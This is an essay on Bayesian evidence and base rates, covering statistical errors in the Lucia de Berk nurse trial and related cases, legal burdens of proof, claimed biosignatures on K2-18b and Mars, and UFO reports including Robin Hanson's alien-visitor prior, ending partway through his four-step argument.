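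Nurses may also differ in how many incidents they witness for innocent reasons. It is the nurse who decides when to call a doctor, and some call sooner than others. Nursing staff told Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong that dying patients tend to die during the shifts of nurses they feel comfortable with. The three therefore let incident rates vary from nurse to nurse along an exponential curve. On average, a nurse would witness 3.13 incidents in 201 shifts, and the chance of 14 or more is

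(3.13 / 4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.021

or 1 in 49. They call this variation modest, which seems generous, since it means that if you pick two nurses at random, one will have at least twice the other's rate two times out of three. They had no data on how much nurses really differ. The 1 in 49 is better read as an illustration than as an estimate, but it shows how heavily Elffers's result depended on treating nurses as interchangeable.

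The data were poor as well. De Berk had worked three shifts on ward 41, not one, and correcting that alone cuts the 342 million to about 115 million. Hospital staff compiled the list of incidents partly from memory, after they had begun to suspect her. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007), written while she was still in prison, argued that investigators had discarded events in other nurses' shifts. In one case, staff first attributed an incident to de Berk, found that she had been on holiday, and then decided that it had not been an incident. If staff overlooked four incidents among the other nurses' 887 shifts at the children's hospital, the chance there rises from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 30,000, and if they overlooked eight, it rises to 1 in 1,900.

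Honest people can bias such a list. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, describes an experiment in which forensic pathologists judged how a child had died. They were more likely to call it homicide if told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if told that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. A doctor who knows that a suspected killer was on duty may be similarly biased when judging a patient's death. The report therefore recommends withholding such information from the people who classify the deaths.

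### How "not a coincidence" became "murder"

The court called it "extremely improbable" that de Berk had experienced all the incidents by coincidence. Elffers had instead calculated how improbable the incidents would be if only coincidence were at work. The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. It is like concluding that a four-legged animal is probably a dog because most dogs have four legs.

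Suppose there are ten million nurses, ten of whom are killers. Every killer has a certain run of deaths, and an innocent nurse has a one in a million chance of having one. About ten innocent nurses will then have such a run, so a nurse with that record is as likely to be innocent as guilty. Someone who commits the fallacy would put the chance of innocence at one in a million.

Meester and colleagues could not tell whether the first court had made this mistake, but they say the appeal court made it while two of them were testifying. Elffers did not make it, and he also told the judges that ruling out coincidence would not prove murder. De Berk might have been a bad nurse, she might have had harder shifts than her colleagues, or someone might have set her up. The judges gave reasons for dismissing the first two possibilities and ignored the third, which the defence had not raised.

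There were other innocent explanations. Green and colleagues note that de Berk was a well-regarded nurse who had qualified for harder tasks. Around the same time, managers began moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward. Careful nurses may also find dying patients sooner, so more deaths fall in their shifts than in the next nurse's. In Toronto, investigators suspected a nurse after a cluster of deaths on a ward for newborns, before anyone realised that the latex in new feeding tubes and bottles might have been responsible.

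Some judges have treated the two questions separately. Jane Bolding, an American nurse, was on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse was on duty for more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the chance of this was about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her in 1988 because the prosecution had shown only that she was at the scene.

In 2004 the Dutch appeal court convicted de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders. It wrote that "a statistical calculation of probability plays no part at all" in the verdict. But the judges used toxicology to establish one or two murders, then inferred the rest largely because it seemed improbable that so many incidents would occur in her shifts by chance. Several medical experts had called incidents inexplicable partly because she was present, so the same coincidence was counted again as medical evidence.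 For many of the patients, there was no trace of how she could have killed them, and the judges even took this as a sign of her cunning. An innocent nurse is more likely than a killer to leave no such trace, so its absence should have counted in her favour.

A doctor, Metta de Noo, and her brother Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, got the case reopened by examining the medical evidence and campaigning for a review. De Berk left prison in 2008. Re-examination discredited the toxicology evidence, and at the retrial in 2010 the judges acquitted her and praised the nurses for trying to save their patients. They blamed medical errors for shortening some of the patients' lives.

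### The review of Lucy Letby's convictions

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send convictions in England back to the appeal court, is reviewing the case of Lucy Letby. She is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital. According to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*, the commission directed London's Metropolitan Police in July 2026 to make inquiries about one aspect of the original investigation. Officers are thought to be looking at an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. The police opened a formal investigation in August and say it is continuing.

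IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that in November Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review, citing concerns about the prosecution expert Peter Hindmarsh and alleged failures to disclose information. CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* reports that in September the chair of a public inquiry found a "complete failure" to protect the babies at the hospital. The inquiry did not review the convictions, which stand. De Berk's acquittal shows that courts can get such cases wrong, but it does not establish what happened in Chester.

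### The odds that a given nurse is a killer

Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a particular health worker is a serial killer at about one in millions, since the world has many millions of health workers and courts establish perhaps a dozen cases a year. Suppose de Berk's prior odds were 1 to a million. If an innocent nurse has a 1 in 49 chance of at least as many incidents as de Berk had, that record has a likelihood ratio of at most 49, even if a killer would be certain to produce it. The table applies this limit to each calculation.

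| Calculation | Chance for an innocent nurse | Odds of guilt, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Elffers | 1 in 342 million | 342 to 1 |
| Elffers's results combined by Fisher's method | 1 in 1.6 million | 1.6 to 1 |
| Red Cross wards only, treated separately | 1 in 45 | 1 to 22,000 |
| All wards, with nurses allowed to differ | 1 in 49 | 1 to 20,000 |

If Elffers's figure had been right, it would have been strong evidence of guilt even from this low prior. The error in the figure therefore mattered more than the prosecutor's fallacy. The figure understated how often innocent nurses have such records, because it left out most of the ways they can come to have them.

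A court also considers other evidence. Meester and colleagues describe a calculation by the econometrician Aart de Vos, who started from a prior of 1 in 100,000 and assigned a likelihood ratio to each of four facts. The last two columns of the table repeat his calculation with no weight on the toxicology and with a ratio of 49 for the incidents.

| Evidence | De Vos's ratio | Odds of guilt | Revised ratio | Odds of guilt |
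|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 100,000 | | 1 to 100,000 |
| She never confessed | 1/2 | 1 to 200,000 | 1/2 | 1 to 200,000 |
| Two patients had toxic substances in their blood | 50 | 1 to 4,000 | 1 | 1 to 200,000 |
| 14 incidents in her shifts | 7,000 | 1.75 to 1 | 49 | 1 to 4,100 |
| Her diary mentioned giving in to a "compulsion" | 5 | 8.75 to 1 | 5 | 1 to 820 |

De Vos's odds of 8.75 to 1 amount to a probability of about 90%, which falls to about 0.1% with the revised ratios. Meester and colleagues object that his numbers can hardly be justified and that he assumed the four facts were independent. Both objections are fair, but judges who use no numbers still have to decide how much each fact counts. De Vos at least stated his assumptions, so anyone can see how discrediting the toxicology evidence changes the result. His method also needs no correction for how many nurses might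 have come under suspicion, because the prior for a given nurse already reflects how rare killers are among nurses.

When the defence's experts rejected Elffers's number, the judges kept asking them for a better one. They correctly replied that there was no single best analysis, but this left Elffers as the only expert who had given the judges a number.

### When to convict

Even an agreed probability of guilt does not settle the verdict. Let p be that probability. If the court convicts, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false conviction. If it acquits, the expected cost is p times the cost of a false acquittal. Convicting is the less costly choice when

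p / (1 − p) > cost of a false conviction / cost of a false acquittal

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when the odds of guilt exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. A threshold of 95% implies that a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad. De Vos's odds of 8.75 to 1, or about 90%, fall short of both thresholds, so a judge who accepted his figures should have acquitted de Berk even while believing she was probably guilty.

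Under this rule, the odds of guilt needed to justify an action depend on the action. If leaving a killer on the ward is a thousand times worse than wrongly suspending an innocent nurse, the hospital should suspend a nurse once the odds of guilt exceed 1 to 1,000. Checking records does even less harm if the nurse is innocent, so a run of deaths can justify an investigation even when it is too weak to justify a conviction.

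Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, call a burden of proof prudential when it exists because one kind of error does more harm than the other, as with the presumption of innocence. A burden is evidential when the claim is improbable given what people already know, whichever side makes it. A prosecutor who accuses a nurse of murder bears both burdens. In the formula for the sliding bar, the harm from each kind of error sets the required posterior odds, and the rarity of killer nurses sets the prior odds. If the required odds are 10 to 1 and the prior odds are 1 to a million, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 10 million.

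Keeping the two burdens apart prevents double counting. A juror who lowers her estimate of guilt because a wrongful conviction would be terrible, and then insists on a 91% probability of guilt to convict, has counted the same harm twice. Pigliucci and Boudry would take priors from the agreement of relevant experts, which is sensible if the experts form their opinions independently of the accusation, but some experts in de Berk's case did not.

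*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes having enough evidence for a view from having to present it to others. It argues that one side needs more evidence than the other only when the discussion serves some further purpose, such as deciding how to act. Someone who only wants to know the truth needs equally good evidence to believe de Berk guilty as to believe her innocent. Even then, one side can have a greater duty to present its evidence, simply because it saves time for one side to go first. In a criminal trial that side is the prosecution, so a nurse should not have to explain why her patients died.

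### Comparing stories

Some legal scholars doubt that courts weigh probabilities at all. In civil cases, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not, which is usually read as a probability above 50%. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues instead that courts compare the plaintiff's story with the defendant's and choose the more probable one.

His account solves an old puzzle. Suppose a plaintiff must prove both that a driver was speeding and that the crash injured her neck, and that the two claims are independent and each 60% likely. Her whole story has a probability of only 36%, so she would lose under the 50% rule. But it is more probable than any single alternative. There is a 24% chance that the driver was speeding but the injury was older, a 24% chance that he caused the injury but was not speeding, and a 16% chance that both her claims are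 false.

Cheng also explains why courts distrust bare statistics. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. A randomly chosen spectator is slightly more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet few people would make him pay damages. Cheng argues that courts start both sides at even odds and look only at the likelihood ratio. The attendance figures would be the same whether or not this man had paid, so their ratio is 1. Eyewitness testimony that he climbed the fence has a higher ratio, because a witness is much more likely to give it if he did.

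Cheng's rule may describe civil courts well, but it would be dangerous in a trial like de Berk's. A likelihood ratio of 49 gives a 98% probability of guilt if the prior odds are even, but only about 1 in 20,000 if they are one in a million. Cheng acknowledges that his rule neglects base rates, and he extends it to criminal trials only tentatively.

Comparing murder with each innocent explanation separately can also make a nurse who is probably innocent look guilty. Suppose murder has a probability of 40%, and coincidence, harder shifts and biased counting have 20% each. Murder is twice as probable as any other explanation, but the nurse has a 60% chance of being innocent. A criminal court has to add the probabilities of all the innocent explanations, including some that neither lawyer has thought of.

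Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo have developed the comparison of explanations into a general account of legal proof, relative plausibility theory, which they present as an alternative to probability. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility versus Probabilism*, argues that the two are compatible. Relative plausibility describes the court's task of judging whether one explanation is sufficiently better than another, and probability describes a way to do it. Similarly, describing a computer's task as sorting numbers leaves open which procedure it uses. If a court's judgments of plausibility are consistent, so that the order of the evidence makes no difference and nothing counts twice, they follow the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds.

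Lazic's argument seems right but incomplete, because he doesn't say where the prior comes from. He suggests that equal prior odds may be appropriate in many cases, and that a court can treat base rates as part of the evidence instead. Either way, someone has to tell the court how rare killer nurses are. He also expects the defence to offer a real alternative rather than just "not guilty". This is harder for a nurse than for an accused burglar, who can usually say where he was that night, because she may have no idea why her patients died.

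### Why ordinary testimony can convict a murderer

Robin Hanson, who argued that extraordinary claims are extraordinary evidence, has pointed out that courts routinely convict on ordinary testimony even though the prior probability of guilt is very low. By his estimate, about one death in a thousand is a murder, and a victim has about a thousand associates who might have done it. The prior probability that a given person murdered a given associate is therefore about one in a million.

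The arithmetic supports him. If the victim was stabbed in the back, the death was almost certainly murder, which offsets the first factor of a thousand. Suppose a witness then names one of the thousand associates, and that she names the murderer 90% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to name any of the other 999. Her testimony has a likelihood ratio of nearly 9,000, like the newspaper's lottery report, and raises the odds that the man she named is guilty from 1:999 to 9:1. With a little more evidence, the court can pass a bar of 10:1.

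However, mistaken witnesses do not choose names at random. If she would name this man in one in ten of her mistakes because he had quarrelled with the victim, the ratio drops to 90 and the odds of guilt are only about 1 to 11. The quarrel also makes him more likely to be the murderer, which partly offsets the drop in the odds. Courts do convict on such evidence, but to show that they are right to, we would need to know how often they convict innocent people.

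Trials of nurses often start from a similar prior but lack clear proof of murder, such as a body with a knife in its back. Everyone knows who was on duty, but it is unclear whether anyone committed a crime. The patients were often very ill, so they could have died without being murdered. A roster can add some evidence, because a killer would probably be on duty for more incidents than an innocent nurse, but innocent explanations for a similar record limit its weight. Further deaths add little evidence if the same doctors choose which ones to count.

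Other evidence can help distinguish murder from bad luck when the roster cannot. In England, other doctors noticed that unusually many of Harold Shipman's patients were dying, but the police found too little evidence to charge him in their first investigation in 1998. They later learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour. Investigators also found that he had given lethal doses of sedatives to healthy patients and changed their records to make them look ill. An unlucky doctor could easily have a high death rate, but he would have no reason to falsify the records. Green and colleagues add that finding nothing of this kind in a careful investigation may be strong evidence that the deaths have an innocent explanation.

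## Chemical signs of life on other planets

Scientists looking for life on other planets have little to compare their findings with, because they know of only one inhabited planet and understand the chemistry of the others poorly. In 2025 two teams reported substances that living things make on Earth. One team saw signs of a gas on K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away, and the other found unusual minerals in a rock on Mars.

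### A gas on K2-18b

K2-18b has about 8.6 times Earth's mass and circles a small red star every 33 days. Its density fits an ocean of water under a thin hydrogen atmosphere, but *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) notes that it also fits an ocean of molten rock under a thick one. When the planet passes in front of its star, some starlight shines through the atmosphere, where each gas absorbs particular wavelengths.

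*New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) reports James Webb Space Telescope observations of the planet passing in front of its star. The team tried to explain the infrared spectrum with 20 gases, and only two improved the fit: dimethyl sulfide (DMS), which on Earth comes mostly from marine plankton, and the related dimethyl disulfide (DMDS). They reported evidence for one or both at three sigma. An earlier hint of DMS had ranged from 2.4 sigma to less than one, depending on how the astronomers aligned data from different detectors.

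The three-sigma figure is a converted Bayes factor. Depending on how the team processed the data, the spectrum was about 17 to 68 times as probable with the gases as without them. That is weaker evidence than "three sigma" suggests to readers who know that chance produces a deviation that large only about once in 370 tries.

However, when Luque and colleagues analysed all the Webb spectra together in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), they found insufficient evidence for either molecule. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) cites one reanalysis in which adding DMS to the model gave a Bayes factor of only 1.3, and another in which other molecules, such as the hydrocarbon propyne, explained the data better.

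Madhusudhan's own group has since widened its search to more than 150 molecules (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026, *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*). Ten of them, including DMS, improved the fit to both of the team's original versions of the K2-18b spectrum by a factor of at least 7. Chloroethane, an industrial chemical, improved it most. If exactly one of the ten is present and all were equally likely beforehand, the probability of DMS starts at 10% and falls to about 8% with either version of the spectrum. The data favour DMS over none of these molecules, but the probability falls slightly because, on average, the other nine fit better.

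Treating the ten as equally likely probably understates the case for DMS, since some of the others may be very hard to make on such a planet. Binet and colleagues cite a search of more than 650 molecules in which members of the same group found DMS to be the most likely explanation. But that conclusion depends on judgments about the chemistry of a kind of planet that nobody has seen up close.

The survey is better evidence that the telescope detected a real signal. Three of its ten planets are temperate and roughly the size of K2-18b, and all three had similar spectra with hints of complex molecules. The other seven, which are hotter and include some giants, showed no such hints. A fault in the instrument should have affected hot and cool planets alike. However, the best-fitting molecule differs among the three, and the survey observed only one passage of each planet. Even if the three planets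 share some unusual chemistry, it may have nothing to do with life.

### Spots in a Martian rock

In 2024 the Perseverance rover examined a reddish mudstone in a dry river valley on Mars. The rock contained organic carbon and pale, dark-rimmed marks that the rover's team called leopard spots. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the spots probably contain vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulfide. Microbes in mud on Earth often produce these minerals when they use iron and sulfur compounds to get energy from organic matter.

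Chemistry without life can also produce these minerals. Organic matter can react with iron on its own, and heat can drive the reactions that make sulfide, although the team saw no sign that this rock had ever been hot enough. They could not rule out unfamiliar reactions at low temperatures, so they called the find a potential biosignature. They gave no sigma level for life, which would have been of little use because measuring the minerals more precisely would not show how often lifeless mud produces them. Space Daily's *After nearly 70 years of searching, humanity has found no confirmed evidence* (2026) still described the rock in September 2026 as containing only potential biosignatures. The rover drilled a sample, but it is still on Mars, so laboratories on Earth cannot test it.

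The precedent is ALH84001, a Martian meteorite that an American expedition found in Antarctica in 1984. In 1996 David McKay and colleagues reported that it contained carbonate grains, organic molecules, tiny magnetite crystals like those some bacteria make, and shapes resembling microbes. They admitted that each finding could have a non-biological explanation, but argued that the four together were evidence of life.

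This argument is sound if the features are independent. But researchers later showed that heating carbonate can produce similar magnetite, and that water reacting with rock can produce organic molecules. A rock that went through both processes would have several of the features without any life. Most specialists now favour such non-biological explanations, though some dispute remains. The leopard spots need the same caution, since one unknown reaction could have made both minerals.

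### Life as the hypothesis of last resort

Astrobiologists usually try every non-biological explanation before they consider life. An article that Robin Hanson quotes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, traces this practice to Sagan, who called life the "hypothesis of last resort". The practice places the burden of proof on the claim of life, with lifeless chemistry as the null hypothesis.

One reason for the practice is that life may be rare, but another would apply even if life were common. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, point out that sufficiently strange or advanced aliens could explain any observation, and that if they were hiding, they could also explain the lack of one. A hypothesis that fits every possible observation gains no support from fitting the latest anomaly. This objection is strong against vague appeals to aliens but weaker against the Mars claim,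 because that claim is that microbes used particular elements in a particular way.

The article that Hanson quotes challenges the first reason. If life is common in the universe, finding it is not extraordinary, and scientists who demand extraordinary evidence may fail to recognise it. To be 95% sure of life, someone who starts at odds of 1 to a million needs a likelihood ratio of 19 million, but someone who starts at a probability of 10% needs only 171. If 10% is the right prior, the first person is demanding a likelihood ratio more than 100,000 times higher than necessary.

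Hanson thinks the prior for life on Mars is above 10%. Impacts have thrown a lot of rock between Mars and Earth, so microbes could have travelled from one to the other. Mars cooled first, which gave life more time to begin there, and it had plenty of land while water covered the Earth. Following earlier work by other scientists, he concludes that life on Earth is nearly as likely to have started on Mars as here. He adds that the evidence has long been good enough to make life beyond Earth more likely than not, and that intellectuals resist this conclusion partly because whoever proved it would gain great status.

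The argument is clever because it does not require life to start easily. Life began at least once, and Hanson divides the probability of where that happened between Earth and Mars. If the two planets were nearly equally likely, the prior would be close to 50%, so his figure of 10% allows for considerable doubt about whether Mars was suitable and whether microbes could survive the journey.

Any Martian life this argument predicts would be related to ours, so finding it would not show that life is common. The argument also doesn't help with K2-18b, which is much too far away to have exchanged rocks with Earth. Earth's history is a poor guide to how often life begins, because anyone who asks the question must already live on an inhabited planet. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, says this makes extrapolating from our single example doubtful.

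A 10% chance that Mars once had life also differs from a 10% chance that life made these spots. Suppose one in ten such mudstones would have these spots if Mars had never had life, and three in ten if it had. The spots would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise the probability of past life on Mars from 10% to 25%. Hanson would need more evidence of similar strength to go above 50%.

Hanson thinks he has the evidence, and lists disputed signs of life from meteorites in 1961 and 1996 and from the Viking landers in 1976. But most specialists attribute the Viking results to reactive chemicals in the soil, and a list of positive reports cannot be weighed properly without the failures and false alarms. Hanson's point about status also applies in the other direction, since the same reward tempts scientists to announce too early that they have found life.

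### Chemistry that nobody has thought of

To calculate a likelihood ratio for life, scientists need the probability that a lifeless planet would give the same signal. They can estimate this for known reactions, but they also have to allow for undiscovered ones.

Past false alarms suggest that the allowance should be large. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, gives the example of phosphine, a gas that researchers proposed in 2020 as a sign of life with no known false positives on rocky planets. Another group reported it on Venus soon afterwards, and by 2024 chemists had proposed several ways to make it without life, including one that involves volcanoes. Oxygen, long the favourite sign of life, now has at least three sources that don't involve life. Chemists had also made DMS without life in a laboratory before the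 K2-18b announcement.

Kipping and Wright worked out how much this uncertainty matters. Let S be the odds, after counting the evidence, that no known process apart from alien life can explain a signal. Let u be the probability that an undiscovered natural process is responsible if no known one is. Then

odds of alien life = (1 − u) / (u + 1/S)

If u is 50% and S is 20, the odds of alien life are about 0.9 to 1. If years of further observation raise S to a million, the odds rise only to 1 to 1. Better data can rule out known chemistry as the explanation, but the odds can never exceed (1 − u)/u. To reach odds of 10 to 1, u must be below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Kipping and Wright call this the Alien Hunter's Criterion, and say that anyone who claims to have found aliens implicitly claims to meet it.

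The same kind of limit applied to Mrs Stewart's card guesses and to OPERA's neutrinos, but those experimenters could look for a mirror or a loose cable. An unknown reaction on a planet that nobody can visit is much harder to look for.

The formula assumes that the signal itself does not help distinguish aliens from undiscovered natural processes. This is reasonable for one gas in a blurry spectrum, but not for Kipping's own example of a laser that flashes the first hundred digits of pi, because it is hard to imagine a natural cause for that. Scientists can also reduce u by experiment. If chemists tried for years to make leopard spots in sterile mud and failed, an undiscovered reaction would become a less plausible explanation.

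### When the rate of false positives is unknown

Surveying many planets might settle the question even if studying one cannot. Kipping imagined a survey with a detector that never misses a signal or registers one that isn't there. A planet gives a positive result if life, something else, or both produce the signal. He called the probability that something else produces it the confounder rate, and asked what the survey could show about whether any of the planets has life.

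The survey works well if we know how often lifeless processes produce the signal. If they produce it on half of all planets, five positives out of five favour life by more than 10 to 1, which Kipping counts as strong evidence. If they produce it on 90% of planets, reaching that threshold takes 34 positives out of 34.

But suppose that nobody knows the rate, and treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Do the same for the proportion of planets where life produces the signal. If there is no life, the probability that all N planets are positive is 1/(N + 1). If there may be life, that probability is larger by a factor of

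1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This sum is the Bayes factor for life, and it grows extremely slowly. When all N planets test negative, the Bayes factor against life is N + 1.

| Planets surveyed | If all are positive, factor for life | If all are negative, factor against life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 25 | 3.9 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1,001 |
| 12,366 | 10 | 12,367 |

Nine negative results are strong evidence against life, but strong evidence for it takes 12,366 positive results in a row. This is because each new positive mostly shows that positives are common, which a confounder rate near 100% would explain as well as abundant life would. The requirement rises to 44 trillion positives under another standard way of expressing ignorance, and to 67 trillion under one that Kipping devised. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a proposed American space telescope, would examine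 about 25 planets.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, and different ones could raise or lower them. Nine negatives look like strong evidence against the claim only because, under the claim, all proportions of planets with life were equally likely, so life would probably be common. If life produced the signal on one planet in a thousand, nine negatives would be almost certain anyway. The wide range of effect sizes that Bem's critics assumed had the same fault.

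The number of positives required is just as sensitive to assumptions. If the confounder rate cannot exceed 99%, 83 positives are enough, and if it cannot exceed 50%, three are. Kipping thinks any such ceiling is hard to justify, and he is right that nobody could defend 99.9% over 99.99%. But assuming complete ignorance about the rate implies a one in ten chance that lifeless processes produce the signal on more than 90% of planets, which is hard to believe of a gas as unusual as DMS. Even a rough ceiling that chemists could defend would help the search more than observing thousands of extra planets.

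### Comparing two groups of planets

To get around this problem, Kipping borrows a method from medical trials. It divides the planets into two groups that differ in how often they have life but share the same unknown confounder rate. Lifeless chemistry then cannot explain a large difference between the groups.

The improvement is dramatic. With 24 planets in a single group, 24 positives favour life by less than 4 to 1. If the same 24 planets form two groups of 12, and one group is all positive and the other all negative, the factor is about 33,000. The negatives make the positives informative, because they show that lifeless processes do not produce the signal everywhere. Of the 169 possible combinations of results from two groups of 12, Kipping found that 40 would be strong evidence for life. (That is 24% of the combinations, not a 24% chance of success, since they are not equally likely.)

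Two suitable groups of planets are hard to find because almost anything that makes a planet better for life, such as its temperature, also changes its chemistry. In the survey by Binet and colleagues, three temperate planets had hints of complex molecules and seven others did not. This would favour life by about 6 to 1 if confounders were equally common in both groups. They almost certainly aren't, since heat breaks up many complex molecules whether or not there is life.

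Kipping tentatively suggests comparing Earth-sized planets that have a habitable neighbour with similar planets that have none. If life travels between neighbours, as Hanson thinks it may have done between Mars and Earth, life should be more common in the first group, while the chemistry should be much the same in both groups. But astronomers don't yet know whether enough planets with habitable neighbours exist near us, and the method fails if life seldom travels.

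### Looking and believing

Jason Wright, Kipping's co-author in 2023, regards Sagan's maxim as essentially Bayes' theorem in words. He warns against confusing two claims that an enthusiast for alien life might make: that other scientists have set the prior too low, and that the evidence has made the posterior probability nearly 1. Sceptics often respond to the first claim as if it were the second.

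Wright gives an example from his own thinking. He once thought it almost impossible that an earlier technological species had lived on Earth, because he assumed it would have left obvious traces. Other researchers persuaded him that the traces might have vanished. He still thinks such a species unlikely, but no longer puts the probability so close to zero.

A prior can therefore be high enough to justify a search even when the posterior is still too low to justify belief. Someone who gives life on Mars a 10% chance shouldn't believe in it, but should be keen to get the spotted rock into a laboratory. Wright wants searchers to be open to unlikely hypotheses and to decide in advance what evidence would be enough. He thinks the maxim should apply most strongly when researchers believe their search has succeeded.

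When the University of Cambridge announced the K2-18b result, it said that another 16 to 24 hours of observation might bring the signal to five sigma. That is little telescope time for such a question, yet Binet and colleagues list no new observation of the planet with the same instrument. Five sigma would make it much more likely that the gas is there, but chemists would still have to find out whether a planet like K2-18b can produce the gas without life.

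## Unidentified flying objects as alien craft

Astronomers who look for life elsewhere have only a few faint measurements. People who think aliens have visited Earth can cite more than 100,000 reports of unidentified flying objects (UFOs), but few of these include enough data to show what the witness saw. Robin Hanson, who thinks life on Mars is quite likely, also thinks the best UFO reports make alien visitors a serious possibility. His critics dispute both his prior and his reading of the reports.

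### What people have seen

UFO reports range from a distant light that one person saw for a few seconds to cases that combine several kinds of evidence. In the best-known of these cases, from November 2004, radar operators on an American warship off California tracked unidentified objects. Two Navy pilots, David Fravor and Alex Dietrich, then saw a white object shaped like a Tic Tac mint that seemed to manoeuvre unlike any aircraft they knew. Another airman later filmed something with an infrared camera.

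The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates such sightings, which it calls unidentified anomalous phenomena, or UAP. According to AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, the office received 319 new reports in the year to May 2025. Analysts explained 114 as ordinary things such as balloons, birds, satellites and, in one case, a person with a jet pack. They archived 191 because they had too little data to analyse, and selected nine for further study.

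When AARO released these figures in July 2026, *Gillibrand Statement On Release Of FY2025 AARO Report* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, described 205 of the reports as unresolved. This is accurate, but it makes a lack of data sound like a mystery. *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026) notes that AARO's director has told the Senate that the office has no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings, activity or technology. *Pentagon report* (Tucker, 2024) describes an earlier Pentagon review of decades of sightings that also found no sign of aliens.

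AARO also solved 256 older cases that year, for a total of 370 solved cases, none of which involved an alien craft. This is only weak evidence that the unsolved cases are ordinary too, because a real alien craft would match no known balloon or satellite and so would probably have stayed unsolved. The effect of better tools is more informative. When analysts acquired a new way to model sunlight glinting off satellites, they used it to explain 238 reports.

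Loeb (2026) writes in *A UAP Science Advisory Council to the U.S. Government* that AARO could not explain about 40% of the phenomena that law enforcement officers reported over two days in October 2023. The phenomena included an orange orb that seemed to launch smaller red ones.

### Videos that do not show the distance

In May 2026 the US government began publishing its UFO files in batches. Richardson's *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (2026) reports that the November batch included a 1952 CIA study of hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings. CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (2026) describes a contractor's plan from the same batch for a vault to hold such material. The contractor was still looking for the material, so the plan shows only that someone hoped to find it. The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly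 Resolution Office (AARO) says there is no evidence that the government or any company has ever had such material.

The files also include many videos from military aircraft. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026), in *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*, examined 112 of them and found that none contained enough information to work out an object's speed. The main difficulty is that a camera records angles, and

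speed across the line of sight = angular speed × distance

In one video, an object crosses the view at about 2.1 radians per second. If it was 10 metres away, it was about 12 centimetres wide and passed the aircraft at 21 metres per second or more, which is consistent with a bird. If it was one kilometre away, it was 12 metres wide and moving at more than 2,000 metres per second, several times the speed of sound. Kopparapu told Hanks (2026), in *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos*, that distance was perhaps the most important missing quantity. Even an astonishing video has a likelihood ratio of 1 if it fits a bird and a spacecraft equally well.

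In 2025 an American aircrew over the Middle East reported six small objects moving at an estimated 480 miles per hour and changing direction together. In *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2026) measured the brightness of each object in every frame of the video. All six flickered between 7.1 and 7.9 times a second, out of step with one another, as birds would if each beat its wings at its own rate. A fault in the camera or the video should have affected all six alike.

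The speed was probably an illusion caused by the aircraft's own motion. If the aircraft flies at height H towards a stationary object at height h, the object appears, against the sea, to rush towards the aircraft at h/(H − h) times the aircraft's speed. For an object at 78% of the aircraft's height, that is about 3.5 times. The researchers found similar flickering in 27 objects in twelve other videos. The researchers include Avi Loeb, the Harvard professor who leads a new council that advises the government on UAP (Kovac, 2026, *The White House goes all in on aliens*), and Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society.

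### Hanson's four steps

Hanson considers four explanations for the most puzzling cases: error, hoaxes, secret organisations on Earth, and aliens. He thinks most people dismiss aliens because they assume a minuscule prior, so he tried to estimate that prior himself. He needed a story in which aliens are close enough to have reached us but have not visibly rebuilt our part of the universe. His story has four steps, and he gives each at least a 10% chance if the earlier ones happened:

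1. Life began somewhere else and spread among the young stars that formed alongside the Sun, reaching Earth.
2. Life around one of those sister stars produced a long-lasting advanced civilisation long before now.
3. That civilisation decided not to expand across space, and travelled here to make sure that we don't either.
4. While it waits, it causes or allows the kind of encounters that people report as UFOs.

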